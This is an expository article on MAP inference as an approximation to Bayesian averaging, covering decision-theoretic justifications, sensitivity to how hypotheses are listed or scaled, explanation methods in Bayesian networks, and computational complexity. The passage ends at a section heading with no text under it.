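# Reasoning from the single most probable hypothesis: maximum a posteriori inference as an approximation to Bayesian reasoning

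## The full posterior and its most probable hypothesis

Maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference is a way of reasoning under uncertainty. The reasoner lists the hypotheses that might be true, works out how probable each one is given the evidence, picks the most probable, and from then on treats it as true. A Bayesian reasoner works out the same probabilities but keeps every hypothesis, and answers later questions by averaging over all of them, weighted by probability. Statisticians, computer scientists and logicians often use MAP inference in place of the full Bayesian calculation. The two methods sometimes give the same answer and sometimes opposite ones.

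Both methods are based on degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that people can believe things more or less strongly; someone can be 80% confident that it will rain. A Bayesian spreads her confidence over a set of possibilities, called hypotheses, that are mutually exclusive (no two hold together) and jointly exhaustive (at least one holds). Her degrees of belief in them are never negative and sum to 1.

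### From prior to posterior

Before the evidence arrives, each hypothesis h has a prior probability, p(h). Each hypothesis also makes the evidence E more or less to be expected, and the probability of E on the assumption that h is true is the likelihood, p(E|h). What the reasoner wants is the posterior, p(h|E), the probability of the hypothesis once she has taken the evidence into account. Bayes' theorem connects the three:

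p(h|E) = p(E|h) p(h) / p(E)

The denominator is the sum of p(E|h) p(h) over all the hypotheses. It is the same for every h and serves only to make the posteriors sum to 1.

Mitchell's machine learning textbook chapter *Bayesian Learning* gives a medical example. In a population where 0.8% of people have a certain cancer, a patient tests positive on a laboratory test. The test is positive for 98% of people who have the cancer and negative for 97% of those who do not. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.008 × 0.98 = 0.0078 for cancer and 0.992 × 0.03 = 0.0298 for no cancer. Dividing each by their sum gives posteriors of 0.21 and 0.79. The positive result makes cancer about 26 times more probable, but the patient still probably does not have it.

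"No cancer" is the MAP hypothesis here because it has the highest posterior probability. That probability is called the peak mass, written m, and here m = 0.79. We can identify the MAP hypothesis without the division, since 0.0298 is already larger than 0.0078, but we need the division to compute m. If several hypotheses tie for the highest posterior, they are all MAP hypotheses.

The choice depends heavily on the prior. If the two hypotheses had started out equally probable, only the likelihoods would have mattered, and cancer would have been the MAP hypothesis by a wide margin, 0.98 to 0.03.

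### Averaging and picking

Now suppose the reasoner wants to know something else, whether a statement α is true, and the hypotheses bear on it. Write Δ for her evidence and w for a hypothesis. The full Bayesian answer is the posterior average:

p(α|Δ) = Σ p(α|w) p(w|Δ)

For each hypothesis, she multiplies the probability α would have if that hypothesis were true by the hypothesis's posterior, then adds up the results over all the hypotheses. The formula assumes that, given a hypothesis w, the evidence Δ does not further change the probability of α.

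MAP inference replaces the whole sum with p(α|w*), where w* is the MAP hypothesis. Kido and Okamoto (2020), in *Bayes Meets Entailment and Prediction*, derive this approximation by assuming that the posterior has a sharp peak, so that w* has probability close to 1 and every other hypothesis has probability close to 0, which makes the other terms in the sum negligible.

The two answers differ by at most 1 − m, because the hypotheses other than w* have a combined probability of 1 − m, and at worst all of them disagree completely with w* about α. With a peak mass of 0.99, the reasoner can be off by at most one percentage point, but with a peak mass of 0.4 she can be off by as much as sixty. The definition allows m to be low, since the most probable hypothesis only has to be more probable than each of the others and can still be much more likely false than true.

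In a standard classroom example, someone draws sweets from a bag to find out what share of them is lime. As Poupart (2023) sets out in his lecture slides, the MAP hypothesis after three limes in a row is that the bag holds only lime sweets, so the MAP reasoner gives the next sweet probability 1 of being lime. Averaging over the full posterior gives 0.8, because the three draws have made hypotheses on which the bag also holds cherry sweets less probable without ruling them out.

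### Worlds and sentences

The contrast is easiest to see when each hypothesis determines whether every sentence is true or false. Kido (2020), in *Bayesian Entailment Hypothesis*, uses propositional logic, which has basic sentences such as "it is raining" and "the grass is wet". Each hypothesis is a world, which makes every basic sentence true or false and so settles every sentence built from them with "and", "or" and "not". Two basic sentences give four worlds, and n give 2ⁿ.

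In any one world a sentence is either true or false, so p(α|w) is always 1 or 0. The posterior average, which gives the probability of α, is therefore the total probability of the worlds in which α is true.

Evidence in this setting consists of sentences too. A world in which the evidence is false has likelihood 0 and drops out. The remaining worlds all have likelihood 1, so the reasoner scales them up by a common factor until they sum to 1 again, and their ratios stay as they were. It follows that the MAP world is just whichever of the surviving worlds had the highest prior. Kido and Okamoto's example with the wet grass shows the mechanism:

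| World | Prior | Posterior, given that the grass is wet |
|---|---|---|
| No rain, grass dry | 0.4 | 0 |
| No rain, grass wet | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Rain, grass dry | 0.1 | 0 |
| Rain, grass wet | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Before we look at the grass, the MAP world is the dry one without rain. Afterwards it is the one with rain, and m = 0.6. The MAP reasoner simply concludes that it is raining, while the Bayesian gives rain a probability of 0.6. Both favour rain, but only the MAP reasoner would be surprised to learn that the neighbour had left a sprinkler on.

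Logicians have an older and stricter standard for when a conclusion follows from its premises. On the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* traces to Alfred Tarski's work of 1936, an argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every model in which its premises are true. Here the models are worlds, so a conclusion is a classical consequence of its premises if it holds in every world where they hold, regardless of how probable those worlds are. "It is raining or the grass is wet" is a classical consequence of "the grass is wet", but "it is raining" is not, because one of the four worlds has wet grass and no rain.

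The two methods agree on classical consequences. If α is true in every world that the evidence doesn't rule out, its posterior probability is 1, and it is also true in the MAP world, which is one of those worlds. Kido proves that a converse holds for the Bayesian method if no world has probability zero, so that a sentence has probability 1 given the premises only if it follows from them classically. The two methods can therefore disagree only about sentences that are true in some of the remaining worlds and false in others.

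MAP reasoning can deny a sentence that is probably true under the full posterior. Suppose a machine has stopped, and the evidence leaves three possible worlds: there has been a power cut and the machine itself is sound (probability 0.4), the pump has failed (0.3), or the valve has failed (0.3). The sentence "the pump or the valve has failed" is true in the last two worlds, so its probability is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The MAP reasoner denies it because it is false in the power-cut world, which is the most probable of the three.

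The numbers come from Mitchell, who uses them in a classification example. One hypothesis with posterior 0.4 labels a new case positive and two with posterior 0.3 each label it negative, so "negative" is the more probable label even though the most probable hypothesis labels the case positive. In both versions, the reversal occurs because the two less probable hypotheses, though rivals, agree on the question at hand, and a reasoner who discards them loses that agreement. Such a reversal requires a low peak mass m, because any sentence that is true in the MAP world has a probability of at least m. When m is above one half, every sentence the MAP reasoner accepts is therefore more probable than its denial.

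### When picking is the best thing to do

Even so, a Bayesian would name the most probable hypothesis for one kind of task. To see why, we need a standard for judging acts.

The usual one is expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an act a is its average utility over the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ p(w|Δ) u(a, w)

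The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the theory's "basic slogan" as "choose the act with the highest expected utility".

Now suppose the act is to name one hypothesis as the true one. The loss (utility with its sign reversed) is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for any wrong answer, however wrong it is. Statisticians call this zero-one loss. If the reasoner names h, she loses 1 whenever some other hypothesis is true, so her expected loss is the total posterior of all the others, which is 1 − p(h|Δ). This is smallest when p(h|Δ) is largest, so naming the MAP hypothesis is optimal, and the chance of being wrong is 1 − m. Lecture notes such as the University of Amsterdam's *Maximum a Posteriori Classifier* give the calculation line by line.

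"Power cut" is the best single diagnosis for the stopped machine. It is wrong 60% of the time, but either alternative would be wrong 70% of the time. Someone can consistently give that diagnosis and bet that a part has failed, because the diagnosis names the most probable single cause and the bet covers both of the others.

Kido's claim that anyone who accepts MAP estimation must share his assumption of a posterior with a single peak close to 1 is too strong. Someone who only has to name a hypothesis, under zero-one loss, has good reason to name the MAP hypothesis however flat the posterior is. She needs the sharp peak when she goes on to treat that hypothesis as certain in order to settle other questions.

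The result also assumes that all errors are equally bad. When they aren't, the posterior of each hypothesis should be multiplied by the loss from wrongly rejecting it before the two are compared, a rule derived in the online textbook chapter *Bayesian Hypothesis Testing*. In the cancer case, the posteriors are 0.79 for "no cancer" and 0.21 for "cancer", a ratio of about 3.8 to 1. If missing a cancer is more than about 3.8 times as bad as a false alarm, "cancer" is the better verdict, even though "no cancer" is more probable.

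A more technical condition is that the hypotheses be discrete. When the unknown is a continuous quantity, such as a length, any exact guess has probability zero of being right, so every guess has the same expected zero-one loss. A natural fix is to count a guess as correct if it falls within a small margin of the true value, and then shrink the margin towards zero. But the best guesses need not approach the highest point of the posterior density as the margin shrinks. *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators* (2016) gives a continuous density with a single highest point at 0 for which the best guesses, along a sequence of shrinking margins, never close in on any value between −1/2 and 1/2. This problem does not arise with a finite list of hypotheses.

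### Why people use MAP

Plenty of people use the MAP hypothesis for much more than naming, and they have reasons.

One difficulty with using the full posterior is the amount of computation. It requires calculating a posterior for every hypothesis and then combining all their predictions for each new question, which Mitchell says can be "quite costly". The number of hypotheses grows quickly with the number of attributes. Six yes-or-no attributes have 64 possible combinations, so there are 2⁶⁴ possible rules, about 18 quintillion, for sorting those combinations into positive and negative. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo present MAP as the approximation to use when there are too many hypotheses to sum over, but caution that finding the best hypothesis may also be hard.

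A single hypothesis also gives a definite explanation. A mechanic has to choose which part of a machine to open first, and a patient wants to know what is wrong with her. *Statistical learning Methods*, a set of slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, recommends that "for diagnosis, just pick" the most probable hypothesis. Averaging gives no such explanation, and Mitchell points out that its predictions may not match those of any hypothesis on the list. Not every Bayesian sees a need for a single explanation. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1970 that we would do better to stop asking when a probability is high enough for outright belief and work with the probabilities alone.

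The remaining reason is that the MAP reasoner can keep using ordinary logic. Someone who keeps the whole posterior might try to get plain beliefs from it by accepting every sentence that is more probable than not. For the stopped machine, she would accept that the pump has not failed (0.7), that the valve has not failed (0.7), and that one or the other has failed (0.6), but these cannot all be true. The sentences the MAP reasoner accepts are all true in the same world, so her beliefs are consistent, and anything that follows from them by classical logic is also true in that world.

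## Choosing which hypotheses to compare

To find the most probable hypothesis, a person first has to list the candidates, and she can usually describe the same uncertainty with many different lists. The choice of list often changes the MAP hypothesis but not the posterior average.

### Splitting a hypothesis

Suppose Anna's parcel is missing. She gives probability 0.40 to the courier never having brought it, 0.35 to a neighbour having taken it in, and 0.25 to someone having stolen it from the doorstep. Her MAP hypothesis is that the courier never brought it. She then splits that hypothesis into two that she finds equally likely, that the parcel is still at the depot and that the driver took it to the wrong street. The four hypotheses now have probabilities 0.20, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.25, so her MAP hypothesis is that a neighbour took the parcel in. It changed because she described one possibility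 in more detail, although she learned nothing new about the parcel.

Suppose she wants to know whether the courier firm will give her a refund. It will pay with probability 1 if the parcel went to the wrong street, 0.8 if it is at the depot, 0.2 if a thief has it, and 0 if the neighbour has it. On the longer list, the posterior average is 0.20 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.41. On the shorter list, the chance of a refund if the courier never came is 0.9, halfway between 1 and 0.8, and the average is still 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.41. Splitting a hypothesis leaves the average unchanged because it replaces one term of the sum with parts that add up to it. But the split lowers the MAP answer from 0.9 to 0, because the most probable hypothesis is now that the neighbour has the parcel.

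Splitting a hypothesis into variants can change the MAP choice even when that hypothesis has a high posterior. If we split a hypothesis with posterior 0.99 into a hundred equal variants, each has only 0.0099, so MAP selects a rival with posterior 0.01. The MAP answer is still off by at most 1 − m, where m is the posterior of the selected hypothesis, but m has dropped from 0.99 to 0.01. The bound is therefore 0.99, which is nearly worthless as a guarantee.

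*Relevant Explanations* (Shimony, 2013) illustrates this problem in programs that look for explanations. A man called Jack turns up at some train tracks. Either he meant to go there or someone kidnapped him, and kidnapping is 50 times less probable. But there are 99 equally likely ways of going there on purpose, such as walking or taking a bus. A program that has to name the method along with the intention compares kidnapping with each method separately. Each is only about half as probable as kidnapping (50/99), so the program chooses kidnapping.

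Yuan, Lim and Lu (2014), in *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks*, work through another of Shimony's examples. Mr Smith is healthy with probability 0.8. He spends his holiday at home with probability 0.1 if he is healthy and 0.8 if he isn't, and otherwise goes hiking. A healthy Mr Smith survives with probability 0.99 wherever he goes, an unhealthy one with probability 0.9 at home and 0.1 on a hike. After the holiday he is alive. If "hiking" is a single possibility, these numbers make "healthy and hiking" the most probable combination, with posterior 0.76. There are 100 similar trails, however, and if each has its own entry, "healthy and on this trail" gets less than 0.008. The winner is then "unhealthy and at home", at 0.15. Yet the probability that Mr Smith was healthy is 0.84 in both versions. (One column in the paper's table of scores assumes 0.2 where the text gives 0.1, which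 changes the figures but not the reversal.)

### Three things "most probable" can mean

In examples like Mr Smith's, a hypothesis is a combination of values for several variables, and people who ask for the most probable one may have different things in mind. Consider an engineer whose machine has set off an alarm. She wants to know whether the pump and the valve have failed. The water pressure at the time may have been high or low, and she has no interest in it for its own sake. Her posterior is:

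| Pump | Valve | High pressure | Low pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Failed | Sound | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Failed | Failed | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Sound | Failed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A complete assignment gives a value to every variable, including the pressure. The most probable one, with probability 0.30, is that both parts have failed and the pressure was high.

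Marginal MAP is the most probable assignment to the variables she has chosen, here the pump and the valve. For each combination of pump and valve states, she sums the probabilities over the possible pressures, then compares the totals. The largest total is 0.40, for both parts being sound.

She could also consider each variable separately. The pump has probably failed (0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60) and the valve is probably sound (0.70), so she would conclude that only the pump is broken, which is a third diagnosis from the same table.

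Park and Darwiche (2011), in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, note that diagnosis usually calls for the marginal version. They reserve the name MAP for it and call the complete version the most probable explanation, or MPE. Because marginal MAP is much harder to compute, people often find the MPE instead and read off the variables they care about. Park and Darwiche warn that the result is usually not the most probable setting of those variables, and that choosing the most probable value of each variable separately doesn't produce that setting either.

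The engineer's best choice depends on how she counts mistakes. If she needs the diagnosis of both parts to be right, and any error is as bad as any other, she should use marginal MAP, which is right with probability 0.40, against 0.30 for either alternative. If she wants to get as few parts wrong as possible, she should choose the most probable state of each part separately. The expected number of errors is then 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, compared with 0.9 for "both sound" and 1.1 for "both failed". The most probable complete assignment is best only if she also has to get the pressure right.

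Choosing the most probable value of each variable separately can also go wrong, because the chosen values may contradict each other. For the stopped machine, we would conclude that none of the three faults had occurred, since each has a probability below one half.

The pressure can still matter to the diagnosis after the engineer has summed it out. *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (2022) introduces a test for this. An explanation is MAP-independent of an unobserved variable if it would remain the best explanation whatever value of that variable we observed. The engineer's diagnosis is not MAP-independent of the pressure. If the gauge read high, "both failed" would win by 0.30 to 0.20, but if it read low, "both sound" would remain the best explanation. She therefore has good reason to check the gauge before relying on her diagnosis.

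### Quantities on a continuous scale

When the unknown is a continuous quantity, the choice of scale causes the same trouble as splitting hypotheses in a list. Suppose a doctor tries a new treatment on three patients, and two recover. She wants to know the recovery rate θ, and beforehand she regarded all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Her posterior is a Beta(3,2) distribution, with density 12θ²(1 − θ), which peaks at θ = 2/3.

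Her colleague prefers to express the same rate as log-odds, φ = ln(θ/(1 − θ)). A density is probability per unit of length, and the change of scale stretches some parts of the line more than others. A short interval of length dθ becomes one of length dθ/(θ(1 − θ)), so the colleague has to multiply the density by θ(1 − θ) to keep the probability in the interval the same. The new density is 12θ³(1 − θ)², which peaks at the log-odds corresponding to θ = 3/5.

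Suppose the hospital will adopt the treatment if the recovery rate is above 0.63. The doctor's MAP estimate is 0.667, so she favors adopting it, while her colleague's is 0.6, so he opposes it, although they have the same data, prior and posterior. If they instead calculate the probability that the rate exceeds 0.63, they both get 0.47.

*Validation of Bayesian posterior distributions using a multidimensional Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* (2014) traces the disagreement to that extra factor, called the Jacobian. It enters when we re-express a prior but not a likelihood, so the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the data most probable, is 2/3 on both scales.

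The average of θ is 0.6, while the average of the log-odds is 0.5, which converts back to a rate of about 0.62. These are averages of two different quantities. The average of any one quantity, such as the probability that the next patient recovers, is the same whichever scale we use to compute it.

Changing the parameter can move the peak of a distribution a long way. Cerquides (2021), in *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors*, gives the example of a Beta(½,½) distribution for the bias θ of a coin. The density has peaks at both 0 and 1 when plotted against θ, so it seems to describe someone who is sure that the coin is heavily biased one way or the other. But it has a single peak at θ = 0 when plotted against arcsin θ, and a single peak at θ = 1 when plotted against 1/θ. Anyone who infers a belief from the highest point of the curve will therefore get a different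 answer from each plot.

### The shrinking margin

The standard defence of reporting the peak of a probability density uses zero-one loss with a small margin for error, so a guess incurs no loss if it falls within the margin of the true value and a loss of one otherwise. According to this defence, the best guesses approach the peak as the margin shrinks to zero. *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) calls this "clear" and states no condition except that the peak exists.

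For a given margin, the best guess is the one with the most posterior probability within that distance of it. This probability, divided by the width of the interval, approaches the density at almost every point as the margin shrinks. The textbook argument then concludes that the point where the probability is largest must approach the point where the density is largest. Robert Bassett and Julio Deride explain in *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators* that this doesn't follow, because two functions can grow closer at each point while their highest points stay far apart.

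Their counterexample has a sharp spike of height 1 at zero and infinitely many flat-topped bumps to its right, one beginning near each positive whole number. The bumps get narrower and taller, with heights 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, approaching 1 but never reaching it. The spike is so steep that an interval around zero contains little probability. With a margin of 1/8, a guess of 0 is correct with probability 0.167, whereas a guess in the middle of the bump near 2 is correct with probability about 0.18. With a margin of 1/32, the best guess is on the bump near 4. As the margin continues to shrink in this way, the best guess grows without bound, while the MAP estimate stays at 0.

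The conclusion does hold under a fairly mild condition. For some height, the region where the density exceeds that height must be bounded and contain a small interval (or, with several parameters, a small ball). The counterexample violates this because infinitely many bumps rise above any height below 1. Every density with a single peak and no other bumps satisfies the condition, and so do most densities used in practice, including Beta(3,2).

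Bassett and Deride also prove a weaker result that doesn't need that condition. As long as the density is finite, every MAP estimate is a limit of guesses that are very nearly the best. In the counterexample, the guess of 0 is far from the best guess, but the difference between their expected losses goes to zero.

The doctor and her colleague can still disagree, because Beta(3,2) satisfies the condition on both scales. Equal margins in θ lead to 2/3, and equal margins in log-odds lead to 3/5. The zero-one argument supports one of these peaks over the other only for someone who can say on which scale equal errors are equally bad.

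### Letting the question fix the list

One response is that this is not a problem. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that we accept an answer only as an answer to a particular question, and that the question determines which answers compete. If Anna wants to know whether to complain to the courier, it makes no difference whether the parcel is at the depot or in the wrong street, so she should treat these as one hypothesis. But if she wants to know where to look for it, they are separate hypotheses.

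The drawback is that she accepts "the courier never brought it" in reply to one question and "the neighbour has it" in reply to the other, and these contradict each other. She can act on each answer for its own purpose, but she can't combine them. Kelly and Lin, in *A geo-logical solution to the lottery paradox, with applications to conditional logic*, use the term question-invariance for the natural demand that what Anna believes about her parcel not depend on which question she asked. They prove a series of theorems in which acceptance rules that meet this demand turn out to be trivial. Their own odds-threshold rule also depends on the question. If they are right, replacing MAP with a cleverer rule would not remove this dependence. Someone still has to choose the question, and a program that searches for explanations by itself may have no one to choose it.

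### Leaving out what is irrelevant

Shimony's remedy for such programs is to let an explanation leave out some variables. He works with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows run from each variable to those it directly influences. An explanation may omit a variable if, given the values it does include, that variable doesn't affect the probabilities of the things it would otherwise help to explain. If Mr Smith is healthy, his chance of survival is 0.99 wherever he goes, so the explanation can be just that he was healthy, and the number of trails on the map then makes no difference.

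This isn't enough for Jack. If nobody kidnapped him, whether he reached the tracks depends on the method, because one possible value of that variable is that he used no method. So Shimony also allows an explanation to say that Jack used one of the 99 methods without saying which. Such a group must correspond to a concept on an approved list, and what follows must not depend on which member of the group is true. Without such restrictions, the most probable explanation would always be "anything happens", which has probability 1 and explains nothing. But choosing the approved list is itself a decision about how to divide up the possibilities, and Shimony acknowledges that his explanations remain unstable. If the chance of survival differed very slightly from one trail to the next, the independence would no longer be exact and the program would have to name the trail again.

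Yuan and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test of relevance with a score. For an explanation x of evidence e, it is

GBF(x; e) = p(e|x) / p(e|not x)

which they call the generalized Bayes factor. It equals the odds on x after the evidence divided by the odds before. Their method, Most Relevant Explanation, considers every assignment to some or all of the target variables and selects the one with the highest score. Adding a detail that has nothing to do with the evidence lowers the score of any explanation that the evidence had made more probable, so the method trims such details automatically.

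In one of their tests, current flows through a four-gate circuit that should normally block it. The MAP explanation gives the state of every gate: B and C are defective, and A and D are fine. "B and C are defective" scores 42.62 by itself, and adding that A and D are fine reduces the score to 39.56, so Most Relevant Explanation leaves out A and D. It selects "healthy" as the explanation for Mr Smith's survival whether there is one trail or a hundred. The score is only 1.34, which reasonably suggests that his survival needed little explanation.

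If Mr Smith dies, the list still has some influence on the answer. The method selects "unhealthy and hiking" when the list has a single hiking entry, and just "unhealthy", which is at least part of the first answer, when it has a hundred trails. With the same change, MAP switches from "unhealthy and hiking" to "unhealthy and at home", even though staying at home makes the death of an unhealthy man less likely.

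An explanation can score highly and still be improbable, which is a more serious difficulty. For the patient with the positive cancer test, the score for "cancer" is 0.98/0.03, or about 33, and the score for "no cancer" is about 0.03. Most Relevant Explanation therefore selects cancer, even though its posterior probability is only 0.21. With just two hypotheses, the score is the ratio of their likelihoods, so it does not depend on how rare the disease is. The method is useful for finding what the evidence points towards, but its answer may not be the most probable hypothesis.

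### Making the scale irrelevant

For continuous quantities, Druilhet and Marin (2007), in *Invariant HPD credible sets and MAP estimators*, propose an estimate that doesn't depend on the scale used. They divide the posterior density by the square root of the Fisher information I(θ) and take the value of θ that maximizes the result. The Fisher information measures how well the data can be expected to distinguish θ from nearby values. Changing the scale multiplies the density and the square root by the same Jacobian factor, which cancels when one is divided by the other.

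For a rate such as the doctor's, I(θ) is proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)). Cerquides shows that for a Beta(α, β) posterior the quantity to maximise is θ^(α − ½) (1 − θ)^(β − ½). With α = 3 and β = 2, the peak is at 2.5/4 = 0.625. The doctor and her colleague now get the same estimate, just under the cut-off of 0.63. The correction is much larger for some other posteriors, such as Beta(1.05, 2.05), where it moves the peak from about 0.045 to 0.26.

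The Fisher information is a good choice because it depends on the statistical model rather than on how the parameter is written. *Invariant Bayesian Estimation* argues that one further requirement makes it the only choice. If the prior is the one Harold Jeffreys constructed from the Fisher information to represent ignorance, the invariant estimate is the same as the maximum likelihood estimate.

However, the Fisher information depends on how the doctor planned to collect her data. The estimate of 0.625 assumes that she planned to treat three patients. Suppose she had instead planned to continue until two recovered, and the third patient was the second to recover. The posterior is still Beta(3,2), but I(θ) is now proportional to 1/(θ²(1 − θ)), and the peak is at 3/4.5 = 0.667. The hospital would now adopt the treatment, even though the doctor's plan has no bearing on how well it works.

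The hospital can avoid the problem by applying Levi's advice to the continuous case. It needs to know only whether the recovery rate is above 0.63. The answer is yes with probability 0.47 and no with probability 0.53, on every scale and under either plan, so the MAP answer is no.

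## Finding the most probable hypothesis

MAP is often used because averaging over hypotheses takes a lot of computation, but finding the most probable hypothesis is not always easier. When each hypothesis is a combination of values for many variables, finding the most probable complete combination is in theory easier than averaging, but finding the most probable values for only some of the variables, such as those that make up a diagnosis, with the others summed out, is harder than averaging.

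### How a network stores probabilities

Fifty yes-or-no variables have about 10¹⁵ combinations, too many to list. A Bayesian network uses far fewer numbers. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for each setting of the variables whose arrows lead to it.

Kwisthout (2011), in *Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks*, gives a small fictitious example. Metastatic cancer can cause a brain tumour and raise blood calcium. Paget's disease can also raise blood calcium. A tumour makes severe headaches and memory loss more likely, and the result of a CT scan depends on the tumour and the calcium level. These seven variables have 192 possible combinations of values, but 18 numbers are enough to determine the probability of each combination.

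Suppose a patient has severe headaches and memory loss, and the scan shows no tumour. Her doctor finds the probability of any complete combination by multiplying seven numbers, one from each table. For no cancer, no Paget's disease, no tumour and normal calcium, the product is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.95, or about 0.047.

If the doctor cares only about cancer and Paget's disease, she has to add up four such products for each possible diagnosis, one for every combination of tumour and calcium level. The most probable diagnosis is that the patient has neither disease, with a posterior of 0.74. (Kwisthout prints 0.78, which doesn't match his tables.) With thirty yes-or-no variables to sum out instead of two, she would have to add up about a billion products for each diagnosis.

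### Searching and counting

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the time needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. They work with yes-or-no questions, so we ask whether any combination has a probability above some threshold p, rather than asking for the most probable combination.

A question is in the class NP if we can check a proposed solution in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. One such question is whether a sentence of propositional logic is true in at least one world. Checking one world takes little time, but n basic sentences give 2ⁿ worlds to search.

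The class PP contains questions about majorities, such as whether a sentence is true in more than half of the worlds. One world is not enough to establish that the answer is yes, and the obvious method is to count the worlds in which the sentence is true. NP^PP contains searches in which checking each candidate requires such a count. An example is whether we can fix the truth values of the first k basic sentences so that the whole sentence is true in more than half of the remaining worlds.

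A question is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything else there. Each of these three questions about worlds is complete for its class, and each has a counterpart in Bayesian networks:

| Task in a network | Matching question about a sentence | Complete for |
|---|---|---|
| Find the most probable complete assignment | Is it true in some world? | NP |
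| Find the probability of a sentence | Is it true in most worlds? | PP |
| Find the marginal MAP assignment | Can we fix some basic sentences so that it is true in most of the remaining worlds? | NP^PP |

Park and Darwiche credit the result for complete assignments to Shimony (1994) and the result for probabilities to Littman, Majercik and Pitassi (2001). They prove the marginal MAP result, which Littman had stated without proof.

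The proof turns a sentence into a network. Each of the n basic sentences becomes a variable that is true with probability one half, and each "and", "or" and "not" becomes a variable whose table is the truth table for that word. All 2ⁿ worlds then have the same prior, and the variable at the top of the network is true in exactly the worlds where the whole sentence is true. The sentence is therefore true in some world exactly when a complete assignment with the top variable true has a probability above zero, and it is true in more than half of the worlds exactly when the top variable has a probability above one half. So a fast method for answering these questions about networks could also be used to answer the questions about logic.

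Counting is at least as hard as searching. Kwisthout proves this by taking a sentence S and a new basic sentence x that does not appear in S, and asking whether "S or x" is true in more than half of the worlds. Since x alone is true in exactly half, the answer is yes exactly when S is true in at least one world. Whether counting is strictly harder is an open question. Park and Darwiche report that computer scientists think it very unlikely that any two of the three classes are the same, but nobody has proved that they differ.

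### Who saves by switching to MAP

If the classes do differ, a reasoner who works with complete worlds benefits from switching to MAP, because she replaces a counting problem with a search problem. She also has to search only once, since she can then check whether any sentence is true in the world she found, whereas someone who averages may have to count again for each new sentence. Her search problem is still NP-complete, however, so no method solves it quickly on every network unless P = NP, which would mean that we can quickly solve every problem whose solutions we can quickly check.

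The engineer with the pump and the valve needs marginal MAP, which adds computation rather than saving it. To score even one candidate diagnosis, she has to sum over every variable she left out of the diagnosis, which is the calculation MAP was supposed to avoid. She then has to search among the candidates too.

A polytree is a network with at most one path between any two variables. Averaging and finding the most probable complete assignment are both easy in a polytree, but Park and Darwiche prove that marginal MAP is still NP-complete.

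Marginal MAP is difficult partly because it restricts the order of the arithmetic. Standard algorithms remove variables from a network one by one, summing over a variable's values to average and taking the largest entry to maximise. If every step is of the same kind, the algorithm can take the variables in any order, and a good order keeps the intermediate tables small. Marginal MAP uses both kinds of step, and the sums have to come first. For the engineer's pump and valve, summing over the pressure and then taking the largest total gives 0.40, the probability of "both sound". If she takes the largest entry at each pressure first, she gets 0.30 and 0.20, which add up to 0.50, a probability that no diagnosis has.

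Park and Darwiche measured the effect of this restriction on 100 random networks of 100 variables each. The width, a measure of the largest intermediate table, ranged from 11 to 18 when the variables could be processed in any order, and from 22 to 34 when 25 variables had to be maximised over and the rest summed out. Each extra unit of width doubles the table's size, so an increase from 18 to 30 makes it 4,096 times as large.

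### Settling for a good hypothesis

No fast method can guarantee even an approximation to the most probable hypothesis on every Bayesian network, assuming that P ≠ NP and that randomised algorithms can't solve NP-complete problems quickly either. This holds for all four kinds of approximation that Kwisthout (2015) distinguishes in *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks*: a hypothesis almost as probable as the best one, one that resembles the best one, one among the top few, and one that is probably the best.

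In Park and Darwiche's network, the highest probability is zero if the sentence is false in every world and positive otherwise. An estimate within any fixed factor of that probability would also be zero in the first case and positive in the second, so we could use it to tell whether the sentence can be true. Kwisthout had shown earlier that a fast algorithm also cannot guarantee an answer that resembles the best explanation, because it cannot guarantee to get even one variable right.

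His proof for the top few explanations uses the same kind of splitting that caused Anna's problem with the parcel. He adds an irrelevant variable with, say, ten equally likely values to the network. Every explanation then splits into ten equally probable copies, so copies of the best explanation fill the first ten places. An algorithm guaranteed only to return one of the top ten would therefore return a copy of the best explanation.

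Kwisthout uses these results against an argument he finds in cognitive science, that the brain can be Bayesian even though finding the best explanation is intractable, because the brain only approximates that explanation. He calls the argument "fundamentally flawed". That is fair if the claim is that approximation makes the general problem easy, but the networks that brains or programs deal with may mostly be easier than the worst case.

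Park and Darwiche's method starts from a guess at the marginal MAP assignment and changes one variable at a time, usually moving to the most probable neighbour but occasionally to a random one. One pass through the network scores all the neighbours, and it can eliminate variables in any order, so it avoids the large tables. The answers aren't guaranteed to be accurate, but Park and Darwiche found that they were in many cases.

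Averaging has no general advantage over MAP here, because approximating a probability is NP-hard too. A high peak mass, m, makes the best explanation easier to find. Kwisthout shows that, in a restricted version of marginal MAP, a randomised algorithm can find the best explanation with a small chance of error if that explanation is probable enough, even in a densely connected network. An explanation with probability 0.9 will soon make up most of a set of random draws from the posterior. If two explanations are almost equally probable, telling them apart may take an astronomical number of draws, which is why repeated sampling doesn't solve PP problems in general. MAP's error is at most 1 − m, so MAP tends to be easiest to compute when it is most accurate.

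### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changed

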